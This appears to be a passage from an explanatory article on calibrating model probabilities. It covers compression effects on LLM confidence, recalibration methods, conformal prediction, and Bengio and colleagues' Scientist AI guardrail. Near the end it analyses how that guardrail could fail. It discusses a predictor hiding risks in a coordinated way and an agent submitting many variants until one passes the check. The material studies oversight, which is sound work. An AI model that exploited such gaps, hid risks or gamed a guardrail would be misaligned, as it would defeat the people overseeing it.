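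In one example, *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's stated probabilities for multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but only 44.7% of its answers were right. The student had an average confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%. Another student learned instead from the probabilities of a small classifier that read the teacher's internal state and was much better calibrated. That student had an average confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%.

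Distillation can also improve calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), student image classifiers learned from teacher models on blends of two pictures. Students of well-calibrated teachers were well calibrated, and the student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was less overconfident than its teacher. The blending probably explains some of this, because it trains the student on ambiguous pictures.

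### Lost facts and the confidence that remains

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of quantisation and confidence. It found that 4-bit quantisation with GPTQ, a widely used method, raised calibration error and lowered the probability the model gave to the right answer, mainly on questions where the original model was already unsure. The size of the effect varied between models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer an average probability of 67% before quantisation and 61% after, while another stayed at 71%.

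Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 methods of quantisation and pruning to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and counted the questions that the original model answered correctly and the compressed version got wrong. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, Llama compressed with 4-bit GPTQ gave wrong answers to 22.3% of the questions that the original had answered correctly. With 5% of its layers removed instead, it got 35% of them wrong.

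The compressed model often remained fairly confident in its new, wrong answers. After 4-bit GPTQ, its median confidence in them was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for popular ones, although the original model was right on only 26% of all questions. The researchers measured confidence after recalibrating each version on a fifth of the questions.

This shows that the compressed model's confidence often failed to drop where compression had destroyed a fact, so a user couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the lost facts. It does not show that the model was overconfident overall, because Wu and colleagues selected only wrong answers, and even a calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the answers to which it gives 60% confidence.

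### When a lower ECE means a worse model

ECE fell in 100 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting that Wu and colleagues tested on PopQA. Some of the largest improvements came from models whose accuracy collapsed after compression. With 2-bit GPTQ, for example, Llama answered only 1.05% of the questions correctly and missed 97.3% of those it had answered correctly before compression. Its median confidence on these newly missed questions was about 0.03 for both obscure and popular subjects.

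The ruined model has a low ECE because its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero. If it gives every answer 3% confidence and is right 1% of the time, its ECE is 0.02. In general, ECE can't exceed the sum of average confidence and accuracy, so it approaches zero when both do. The same happens to the almanac forecaster in a place where it almost never rains, because the forecast chance of rain and its actual frequency are both close to zero.

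The Brier score also favors the ruined model if it measures how well each model predicts whether its own answer is right. The ruined model would score about 0.01, while a calibrated model that is right 26% of the time and always states 26% scores 0.19. The ruined model looks better because the failure of its own answers is easier to predict. On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can avoid this by scoring the probabilities of all the options, because the right option is the same for both models.

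For open questions, Wu and colleagues recommend reading ECE together with accuracy, the share of lost facts, the confidence in lost answers and the reliability diagram. Resolution would also expose the problem, because at an accuracy of 1% it can't exceed 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, however the model distributes its confidence.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers, the parts of a network that combine information from different words. The ECE of a Qwen model improved on tests of whether a text is positive or negative, possibly because its confidence and accuracy both fell, which would be a milder version of the trap. On datasets with short labels, calibration error fluctuated as more layers were removed, sometimes much more than accuracy did.

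### Why the studies disagree about direction

The studies measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement about whether compression improves calibration.

| Study | Compression | Confidence measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | GPTQ, 4-bit | Probabilities of the options | Calibration error rose |
| Yang and colleagues | GPTQ and NF4, 4-bit | Probabilities of the options | ECE worse in 58–67% of cases, depending on the method |
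| Wu and colleagues | Quantisation to 2–4 bits, and pruning | Probability of the written answer, recalibrated for each version | ECE lower in 95% of cases on PopQA |
| Xu and colleagues | Weights and intermediate values, 4-bit | Gap between the two leading tokens | Gap shrank by up to 30% |

Recalibrating each version removes most of the systematic shift in confidence that the first two studies measured. The small error that remains shrinks further when the model's accuracy collapses. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with quantisation making raw probabilities worse.

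The choice of measure can also change which subjects a model seems to judge itself well on. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at its original 16 bits and quantised to roughly 5 bits. One measure, the M-ratio, captures how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to how well it should given the model's performance. By this measure, arts ranked highest of four subjects in the original model, at 1.54, and lowest in the quantised model, at 0.61. The two versions' subject rankings had a correlation of zero.

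The AUROC ranking, which makes no adjustment for performance, was the same for both versions, with arts first and science last. The M-ratio changed so much partly because it divides by a measure of performance that was small and differed between the versions. Two unrelated rankings of four subjects agree by chance one time in 24, so one model is weak evidence that AUROC rankings always stay the same after quantisation. But this model's results are a good reason not to choose subjects for extra training by the M-ratio of a different version, as Cacioli did before discovering the problem. That training did not improve the model's self-assessment.

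### Doubt-Preserving Quantization

GPTQ rounds a model's weights with the aim of keeping each layer's output on a small set of sample texts close to the original. Developers call these texts calibration data, although the term has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities. The texts often come from Wikipedia or other websites, which may contain few cases like those where the model is unsure.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing the texts by the original model's doubts. Their method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization, works as follows:

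1. The original model answers a pool of 1,024 questions. Half are science questions, and the other half ask whether a passage contains the answer to a question.
2. Each question gets a doubt score of 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt of 0.98, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10.
3. In the main version, the 96 questions with the most doubt and 32 ordinary texts make up the sample. The selection balances questions that the passage answers with questions that it doesn't.
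4. GPTQ then runs as usual, so the finished model takes no more computing than any other GPTQ model.

The researchers tested the method on eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. When judging whether a passage contained the answer to a new question, the quantised models made the same decision as the originals 85.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the sample came from Wikipedia. The share of questions they judged answerable differed from the originals' share by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 23 with the Wikipedia sample.

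Randomly chosen questions already gave 82.7% agreement, so most of the gain came from using questions instead of encyclopaedia text. Samples with 50% or 100% high-doubt questions did worse than random ones, so part of the advantage of the 75% mixture may be luck.

On six sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the main version agreed with the original model 81.8% of the time. The version made using random questions agreed 83.6% of the time, and the version made with NF4, a method that needs no sample texts, agreed 86.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sample should match the intended use. Their method is designed to reproduce the original's probabilities, so it would also preserve any overconfidence.

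### Comparing the models before replacing one

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that comparing accuracy alone can hide much of how a compressed model differs from its original. In 1,707 comparisons, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models got right was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right.

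An engineer should therefore run both models on the same held-out questions, with the prompts, number of bits and decoding method she will use in deployment. She should first decide how large a difference in accuracy she can accept. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is within this margin when the true accuracies are the same, she needs about 6.2 × d/m² questions, where m is the margin and d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. In Singh's data, d is typically 12%, so a margin of two percentage points requires 1,855 questions, and a margin of one point requires four times as many.

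Suppose she uses 2,000 questions. The original model gets 1,400 right. The compressed model gets 130 of those wrong but correctly answers 120 that the original got wrong. Its accuracy is 0.5 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The whole interval lies within two points of zero, so the compressed model passes.

She then checks how confident the compressed model is in the 130 lost answers, draws reliability diagrams for both models, overall and by subject, and compares their AUROCs. If the original had a recalibration step, she has to refit it for the compressed model. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) shows why, using a model that answers questions about images and a form of compression that discards parts of each image. With the original's recalibration step, the compressed model's ECE was 0.178. A new recalibration step reduced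 it to 0.07 or less, but the AUROC stayed at 0.674, compared with 0.801 for the uncompressed model.

Finally, she counts errors at the threshold that her application uses. Suppose the application shows answers without review when the model's confidence is above 90%. Both models have 800 answers above that threshold, but 40 of the original's are wrong, compared with 80 of the compressed model's. The compressed model has passed the accuracy test, yet it would double the number of wrong answers that reach users unchecked. She should keep the original, or raise the threshold and test again on new questions.

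## Correcting the stated probabilities

An engineer can often correct a miscalibrated system without retraining it. She uses held-out cases with known outcomes to learn how often events occur at each stated probability, and adjusts new probabilities accordingly. Cai and colleagues apply a version of this method, using simulated cases to widen posterior intervals. Recalibration takes little computation and can remove most of a large calibration error, but it adds no knowledge to the system, and it depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones.

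### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers and a score gap of 3, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1. At T = 2, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the probability falls to 0.82. Values of T above 1 lower the system's confidence, and values below 1 raise it. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

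To find T, the engineer does the following:

1. She collects the system's scores and the right answers for a set of held-out cases.
2. She calculates the mean log score on these cases for many values of T.
3. She keeps the value with the best log score and divides all future scores by it.

Temperature scaling became popular after Guo and colleagues tested it on neural networks in 2017. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) applied it to eight image classifiers. The best temperatures ranged from 1.07 to 2.14, so all eight had been overconfident. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 2.6% to 19.9% before the correction and from 1.5% to 5.3% after it. The paper's proposed method, which chooses the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy, gave almost the same results.

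If a system reports only a probability p, the engineer can divide its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number T, but a single T can't correct errors in opposite directions. The system that answered 1,000 questions was overconfident at 0.95, where 85% of its answers were right, and underconfident at 0.60, where 65% were right. The best T here is about 1.64, which changes 0.95 to 0.86 and 0.60 to 0.56. This nearly corrects the overconfidence but makes the underconfidence worse. The ECE still falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

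### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits two numbers instead of one:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

The slope a has the same effect as 1/T, and the intercept b raises or lowers all the probabilities together. For the 1,000 answers, a = 0.44 and b = 0.44 give 0.85 and 0.65. The formula is a smooth curve, so it also corrects probabilities that the system hasn't stated yet. For example, it would change 0.80 to 0.74.

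How well the formula works depends on whether it uses the log-odds or the probability itself. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables of data and images. For yes-or-no events, Platt scaling on the log-odds was one of the three best methods overall. The version that uses the probabilities directly, as the popular software library scikit-learn does, made the forecasts of older models for tabular data worse.

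### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the observed frequency there. It can correct a distortion of any shape, but it gives all the cases in a bin the same probability. If forecasts of 0.91 and 0.99 fall into one bin, the correction discards any information in the difference between them.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, with the rule that a higher stated probability never leads to a lower corrected one. For example, suppose six answers have stated probabilities of 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.93, and turn out to be wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. The method starts with the outcomes, written as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, which breaks the rule, so the method replaces both with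 their average. The corrected probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, 1.

This example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. Any future answer at 0.86 would get a corrected probability of 100%, because the three most confident held-out answers happened to be right. *Beyond ECE* (2026) calls this a well-known problem. It tested corrections on 15 datasets, using a measure that flags high confidence in wrong answers. 6 datasets counted as risky under this measure without correction, 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression.

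Berta and colleagues likewise found that smooth corrections beat binning. Binning methods did well on binned ECE but often worsened the Brier score, so an engineer who checks only the ECE may choose a correction that makes the forecasts worse. Corrections clearly improved the forecasts of image classifiers, but no method consistently improved those of the older tabular models. The comparison didn't include language models.

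### How many labelled cases each method needs

Every correction method requires the engineer to estimate at least how often the system is right. If the true accuracy is 77%, the standard error of that estimate is about 10 percentage points with 16 labelled cases, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000, so an engineer with a small sample can correct only large errors.

Simple methods can also overfit small samples. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 held-out cases right. The best-fitting temperature is then as close to zero as possible, which pushes the system's confidence in every answer towards 100%. Platt scaling can fail in the other direction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) fitted corrections for language models that judge whether other models' answers are right. When each Platt fit used 24 labelled answers, about a fifth of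 the fits had a slope of almost zero, so they gave every answer nearly the same probability.

Isotonic regression sometimes needs few labelled cases. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, used it to correct the confidence of GPT-OSS-120B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The ECE fell from about 64% to 24% with 10 labelled answers, 14% with 25, 6.3% with 50 and 6.0% with 1,000. With 100 it was 9.3%, higher than with 50, so luck plays a large part at these sizes. The model's overconfidence was also so large that a crude correction removed most of it.

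| Method | Numbers it fits | Labelled cases | How it overfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | About 100 for a rough correction | If all cases are right, it makes the system certain |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Somewhat more | The slope can fall to zero or become extreme |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one per case | 50 removed most of a very large error, but the highest and lowest levels need many more | It sets the ends to exactly 0 or 1 |
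| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | About 250 per bin for ±0.05 | Each bin copies the chance error in its own cases |

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per bin for histogram binning. Ten is a bare minimum, because a frequency of 65% among ten cases has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

The number of settings can grow quickly with the number of classes. Matrix scaling, which lets every class's score affect every other class's, has 10,100 settings for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues found that plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling, but a version with strong penalties against unnecessary complexity was the best method for problems with several classes.

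### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction reports a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, instead of correcting the probabilities. This guarantee holds even if the model is wrong.

With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, the engineer gives each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the right answer. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new case, she reports every answer whose score, 1 minus its probability, is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, she includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.7 for benign, 0.2 for a cyst and 0.1 for a tumour would get the set "benign or cyst".

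The proof requires the 99 held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable.

1. Because the cases are exchangeable, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, if there are no ties.
2. That score is at or below the 90th smallest held-out score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower.
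3. This has a probability of 90/100, and it is exactly when the reported set contains the right answer. Ties can only raise the coverage.

For n held-out cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) uses the same formula. If this position is higher than n, the method must report every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 9 held-out cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

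The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the probabilities. A system that assigns them at random still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will be too large to be useful. The 90% is also an average over possible held-out samples. For any one sample of 99 cases, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

More importantly, the guarantee doesn't apply to particular cases or groups. If 90% of scans are easy and their sets contain the right answer 96% of the time, coverage on the other 10% can be as low as 36% while the overall figure is still 90%. A doctor can't tell a patient with a difficult scan that her set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, or assume that sets with only one answer are right 90% of the time. The engineer can restore the guarantee within each known group by setting a separate threshold for it, but this requires enough held-out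 cases from every group. Guaranteeing coverage for a single patient would require many held-out patients exactly like her.

### What recalibration cannot add

Recalibration changes the probabilities assigned to cases but doesn't help the system tell cases apart. A strictly increasing correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Isotonic regression, however, can give the same probability to cases that had different ones, which usually loses some information about their order.

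Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are three or more answers. It can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, although it never changes the order of the answers within a case. One case might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.47, so the first case now has the higher confidence. Such changes are a side effect and may improve or worsen the ranking.

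A correction that uses only the stated probabilities can't raise their resolution above what perfect recalibration would give. But it can destroy resolution, for example by replacing every forecast with the base rate, as the almanac forecaster does. Berta and colleagues therefore judge corrections by how much they improve the Brier score, which would reflect the loss of resolution.

### A good ECE and a decision score near zero

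Wu and colleagues measured what recalibration is worth to someone who has to decide whether to use an answer. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives one point for using a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) points for using a wrong one, which is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests with a threshold of t. The user accepts every answer with a stated confidence s of at least t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

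s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one

This is also one of the training rewards that Tan and colleagues studied. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. A right answer earns at most 1 point, but a wrong answer loses 2.05 points at 95% confidence and 8.2 at 99.99%.

The researchers asked five language models for answers and confidence on SimpleQA, fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000.

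| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 |

The correction did very well on ECE but poorly on a separate score, where higher is better. Llama answered only 19.4% of the questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence every time would have scored about 0.020. The corrected confidence scored hardly better, at 0.024. The same answers would have scored 0.194 if the model had given 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

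Correcting the confidence mostly helps users by protecting them from bad answers. Someone who wants to be at least 75% sure loses three points for each wrong answer she uses. If she trusted the original confidence and accepted everything Llama said, she would lose about 2.2 points per question. With the corrected confidence, she would probably reject nearly all the answers, which would bring her loss close to zero but leave her without the facts she wanted. To get those, she needs a model that answers more questions correctly, or a confidence signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

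A high BAS can also come mainly from accuracy. Llama was right 84% of the time on medical exam questions and scored 0.57 without correction. Always stating 84% would have scored 0.55, so it is useful to compare any BAS with the score for always stating the model's accuracy.

These are older models, and SimpleQA is unusually hard for them. Good confidence estimates can help more when a model is right more often, but the same limit on recalibration applies.

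### When deployment data differ from the held-out data

A correction is based on how often the system was right at each stated probability on the held-out cases, so it becomes out of date if those rates change. The engineer may replace 0.95 with 0.85 because 85% of the held-out answers given at 0.95 were right. If users then start asking harder questions and only 60% of the answers given at 0.95 are right, the corrected system will still state 0.85.

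Researchers still cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on changed data, for its finding that calibration commonly gets worse on such data. The problem remains in newer systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature for a satellite-image model on clear images. On images with heavy artificial cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

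*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections improved the calibration of recent image classifiers on mildly corrupted pictures but could worsen it on severely corrupted ones. Corrections can worsen calibration when a model is underconfident on clean pictures. If it states 80% confidence and is right 88% of the time, recalibration raises its confidence to 88%. If corruption then lowers its accuracy to 60%, the correction has increased the error from 20 to 28 percentage points.

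Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. Each language model judged 40 answers per task. They fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task, applied them to another task, and compared them with corrections fitted on 16 answers from that second task. The table covers eight small models, with 448 transfers in all. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

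| Correction | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The borrowed temperature still helped on average, but mainly because the original confidence was so bad. The mean Brier score was 0.414 before correction, whereas always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. Even the temperature from the new task only lowered the score to 0.243. For four stronger models, whose original confidence was better, borrowed Platt scaling made the average score slightly worse, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new task clearly improved the score. Individual results are noisy with so few answers per task, but the comparison suggests that a few labels from the new task help more than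 a larger number from another task.

The engineer can't reliably detect the problem by comparing accuracy between tasks. Afrin and Shihab describe a system that states a probability of 25% half the time and 75% the other half, and is calibrated on one task. On a second task, the events it calls 25% likely happen 75% of the time, and those it calls 75% likely happen 25% of the time. Its accuracy and mix of forecasts are the same on both tasks, but every forecast on the second is off by 50 percentage points.

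They also prove that no method can be guaranteed to correct the probabilities using unlabelled data alone. If the new cases would look the same whether the event occurs 25% or 75% of the time, the method must produce the same probability in both situations, and that probability will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

A repair is possible under an extra assumption, such as that only the mix of cases has changed. If medical questions make up 10% of the held-out cases but 40% of the cases in use, the engineer can fit the correction with a weight of 4 on each medical case and two thirds on every other case. Weighting works only if the held-out data include enough of every kind of case. In the test by Afrin and Shihab, the tasks hardly overlapped, and weighting made no difference.

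Another option is to include unusual data when fitting the correction. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that this significantly improved calibration on changed images, so some corrections can help even where temperatures fitted only on clean data fail.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of cases and answers. If that distance is 0.2, a target of 90% guarantees only 70%. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves a bound based on this distance and reports that actual coverage stayed well above it, even when a model calibrated on school mathematics was given difficult science questions. But the engineer can't calculate the bound without knowing how far the new cases differ from the old ones.

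### Recalibrating without labels

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of pretrained language models, which are often better calibrated than the assistants that developers make from them. The method gives both versions the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and chooses the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's, measured by KL divergence.

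Problems arise when the two versions prefer different answers. If the assistant gives A 95%, and the pretrained model gives A 40% and B 60%, no temperature can make the assistant prefer B. The closest it can get is 50% for each, at an infinite temperature. A few such questions can therefore make the assistant underconfident on all the others. An earlier method, DACA, leaves out every question on which the versions disagree, but this also discards useful evidence that the assistant is overconfident.

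SupportCal keeps those questions but gives them less weight. It first divides the pretrained model's probability for the assistant's answer by that model's probability for its most likely answer, which here gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. It then calculates the same ratio for one or more other pretrained models and multiplies the first ratio by their average. If that average is 0.75, the question gets a weight of 0.5. Questions on which the versions agree get a weight of 1.

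On a set of medical exam questions, the average ECE of 12 assistants was 31.9% before correction, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. On mathematics questions, the averages for seven assistants were 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%. Most of the improvement came from DACA's earlier idea of matching the pretrained model. One assistant still had an ECE of 11% on the mathematics questions after correction. Luo and colleagues didn't compare the method with temperature scaling on labelled answers, so their results don't show how much accuracy the engineer loses by not using labels.

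SupportCal needs a fixed list of possible answers and the assistant's own pretrained version, which developers of closed commercial models rarely release. It also assumes that the pretrained model is well calibrated on the questions being asked. If that model is overconfident about a new disease, SupportCal will pass that overconfidence on to the assistant, and the engineer can't detect this from the unlabelled questions. Testing this assumption takes labelled answers, which the engineer could also use to fit a temperature directly.

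## Reporting uncertainty for a decision

Recalibration leaves some error in a probability, and whoever acts on the number needs to know how much. Suppose a program at the pump plant proposes changes to the pump settings, and the manager allows a change only if the probability that it causes an unplanned shutdown is below 1%. For one change the program computes 0.7%, but its approximation error may reach 0.5 percentage points. The probability could therefore be as high as 1.2%, so the program withholds the change.

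### What the margin costs

Adding 0.5 percentage points to every computed probability has the same effect as lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5%. If 1,000 changes have a computed probability of 0.7% and that figure is right, 7 of them would cause a shutdown. Withholding them all prevents those 7 shutdowns but gives up 993 harmless changes.

Whether adding a margin is worthwhile depends on the costs. A limit of 1% minimises average cost when a shutdown costs 99 times what a harmless change gains. Taking the gain from one harmless change as the unit, withholding the 1,000 changes loses 993 − 7 × 99 = 300 if the probability is 0.7%, but saves 12 × 99 − 988 = 200 if it is really 1.2%. A manager who cares only about average cost, and who thinks the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, should therefore compare 0.7% with 1% and add no margin.

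The margin makes sense if she has promised that no change with a risk above 1% will go ahead. It also protects her against a program that keeps trying until something passes. Suppose the program submits 20 variants of a change, each with an exact posterior probability of 1.2%, and the computed values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Without the margin, there is a 99% chance that at least one variant comes out below 1% and passes. The margin reduces the chance that any variant passes to about 5%.

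More computing can be a better option than refusing the change. If the error comes only from random sampling, an estimate of 0.7% from 1,100 independent draws has a margin of about 0.5 points, or two standard errors. With 4,400 draws, the margin shrinks to 0.25 points. If the estimate stays at 0.7%, the upper value is then 0.95% and the change can go ahead. Extra draws don't reduce the error from a mean-field approximation or a wrong model.

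### A guardrail built on a posterior

The plan for a Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, depends heavily on this step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

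An average over theories can hide a serious risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Their method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm. An invented example shows the difference:

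| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.94%, which is below a limit of 1%. The cautious method selects theory B and reports 5%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the reported value is at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory, provided that the true theory is among the candidates and has a nonzero prior. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. If theory C is true in the example, the real risk is 40% and there is not yet enough data for the guarantee to hold.

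### What the accuracy argument assumes

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the predictor in more detail. Its training data would distinguish "the manufacturer stated that the valve is safe" from "the valve is safe", so that the predictor treats most text as evidence of what people said. Training would then push its answers towards the exact posterior. The argument that the answers become accurate rests on several assumptions:

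- A correct model of the world is among the candidates, and the causal laws behind past events also govern future ones.
- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them to mislead the predictor.
- The predictor learns what factual statements mean, even in fields where nearly all its data are claims by people.
- With enough computing, its answers get close to the posterior on almost all the questions it will face in use.

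Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that confident errors become rare depends mainly on the last assumption, that large gaps between the stated probability and the posterior become rare. For example, if an AI states a probability of harm below 1% when the posterior is above 2%, the gap is more than one percentage point, so such errors must become rare if gaps that large do. The deduction is sound, but the paper assumes that large gaps become rare and doesn't estimate the computing required. Errors could also be rare among all the questions asked but concentrated on the few dangerous actions.

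Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing. This is plausible for errors that come from approximation, but more computing would not fix a false assumption shared by every candidate model, such as that two alarms on one sensor are independent.

### Averaging, margins and the guardrail's rule

The design reduces approximation error by averaging. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might matter for a question, such as "the backup valve is stuck". The predictor draws truth values for these statements from its own probabilities, answers the question under each set of values, and averages the answers.

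Averaging over explanations takes many draws when a rare explanation affects the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the valve is stuck, in which case the change causes a shutdown 70% of the time, and that the change is otherwise safe. The probability of a shutdown is then 0.7%, but there is a 37% chance that none of 100 draws includes a stuck valve and the average is zero. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 percentage points takes about 4,900 draws. If the Explainer never proposes a stuck valve, averaging can't add the risk that the network's direct estimate leaves out.

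Bengio and colleagues use a margin to account for the remaining error. If the computed probability is within δ of the posterior, then a computed value below 1% − δ guarantees a posterior below 1%. The change at the plant was withheld under this rule. But the guarantee holds only if δ is large enough to cover the actual error. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work, and suggest an explicit estimator of the error as an engineering project.

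The proposed guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release when the increase reaches a limit. Because this measures relative risk, a limit of 1 would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, a log-odds increase of 1.10, but release one that raises it from 20% to 40%, an increase of 0.98. An engineer would probably want an absolute limit as well. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe option, which is often false in an emergency.

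Small risks add up too. If the plant makes 100 independent changes with a 0.7% risk each, the chance of at least one shutdown is about 50%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for total risk, but leave the builders of a real system to work out how the limit for each answer must relate to the limit for total risk.

### Scope and objections

The paper's safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training accidentally produces a predictor that hides risks in a coordinated way. The probability of this is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar prediction error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because sustaining a serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing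 in training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither number can be computed directly in practice.

To illustrate why R should be small, they describe a chatbot that could cause harm only if the guardrail made 10,000 particular errors. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the joint probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because if a single blind spot would produce all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors have it, the joint probability is 1%.

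The theorem does not address unintended errors caused by too little data or computing. Margins are supposed to cover these errors, so the guardrail's safety depends on a δ that nobody yet knows how to measure. The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor, and whether even the exact posterior would be enough to identify the relevant hazards.

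One objection Bengio and colleagues discuss is that a network might represent a danger internally that never appears in its stated explanations. They reply that the explanations must contribute to the prediction and that training penalises contradictions among them, but they accept that this only partly solves the problem.

Another objection is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability q raises the chance to 0.02 + 0.8q. Publishing 2% would make the chance 3.6%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 10%, since 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10. The design looks for such self-consistent values, and auditable code outside the predictor chooses among them if there are several. But here publishing the accurate forecast makes a run five times as likely as publishing nothing,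 so the guardrail might still withhold it.

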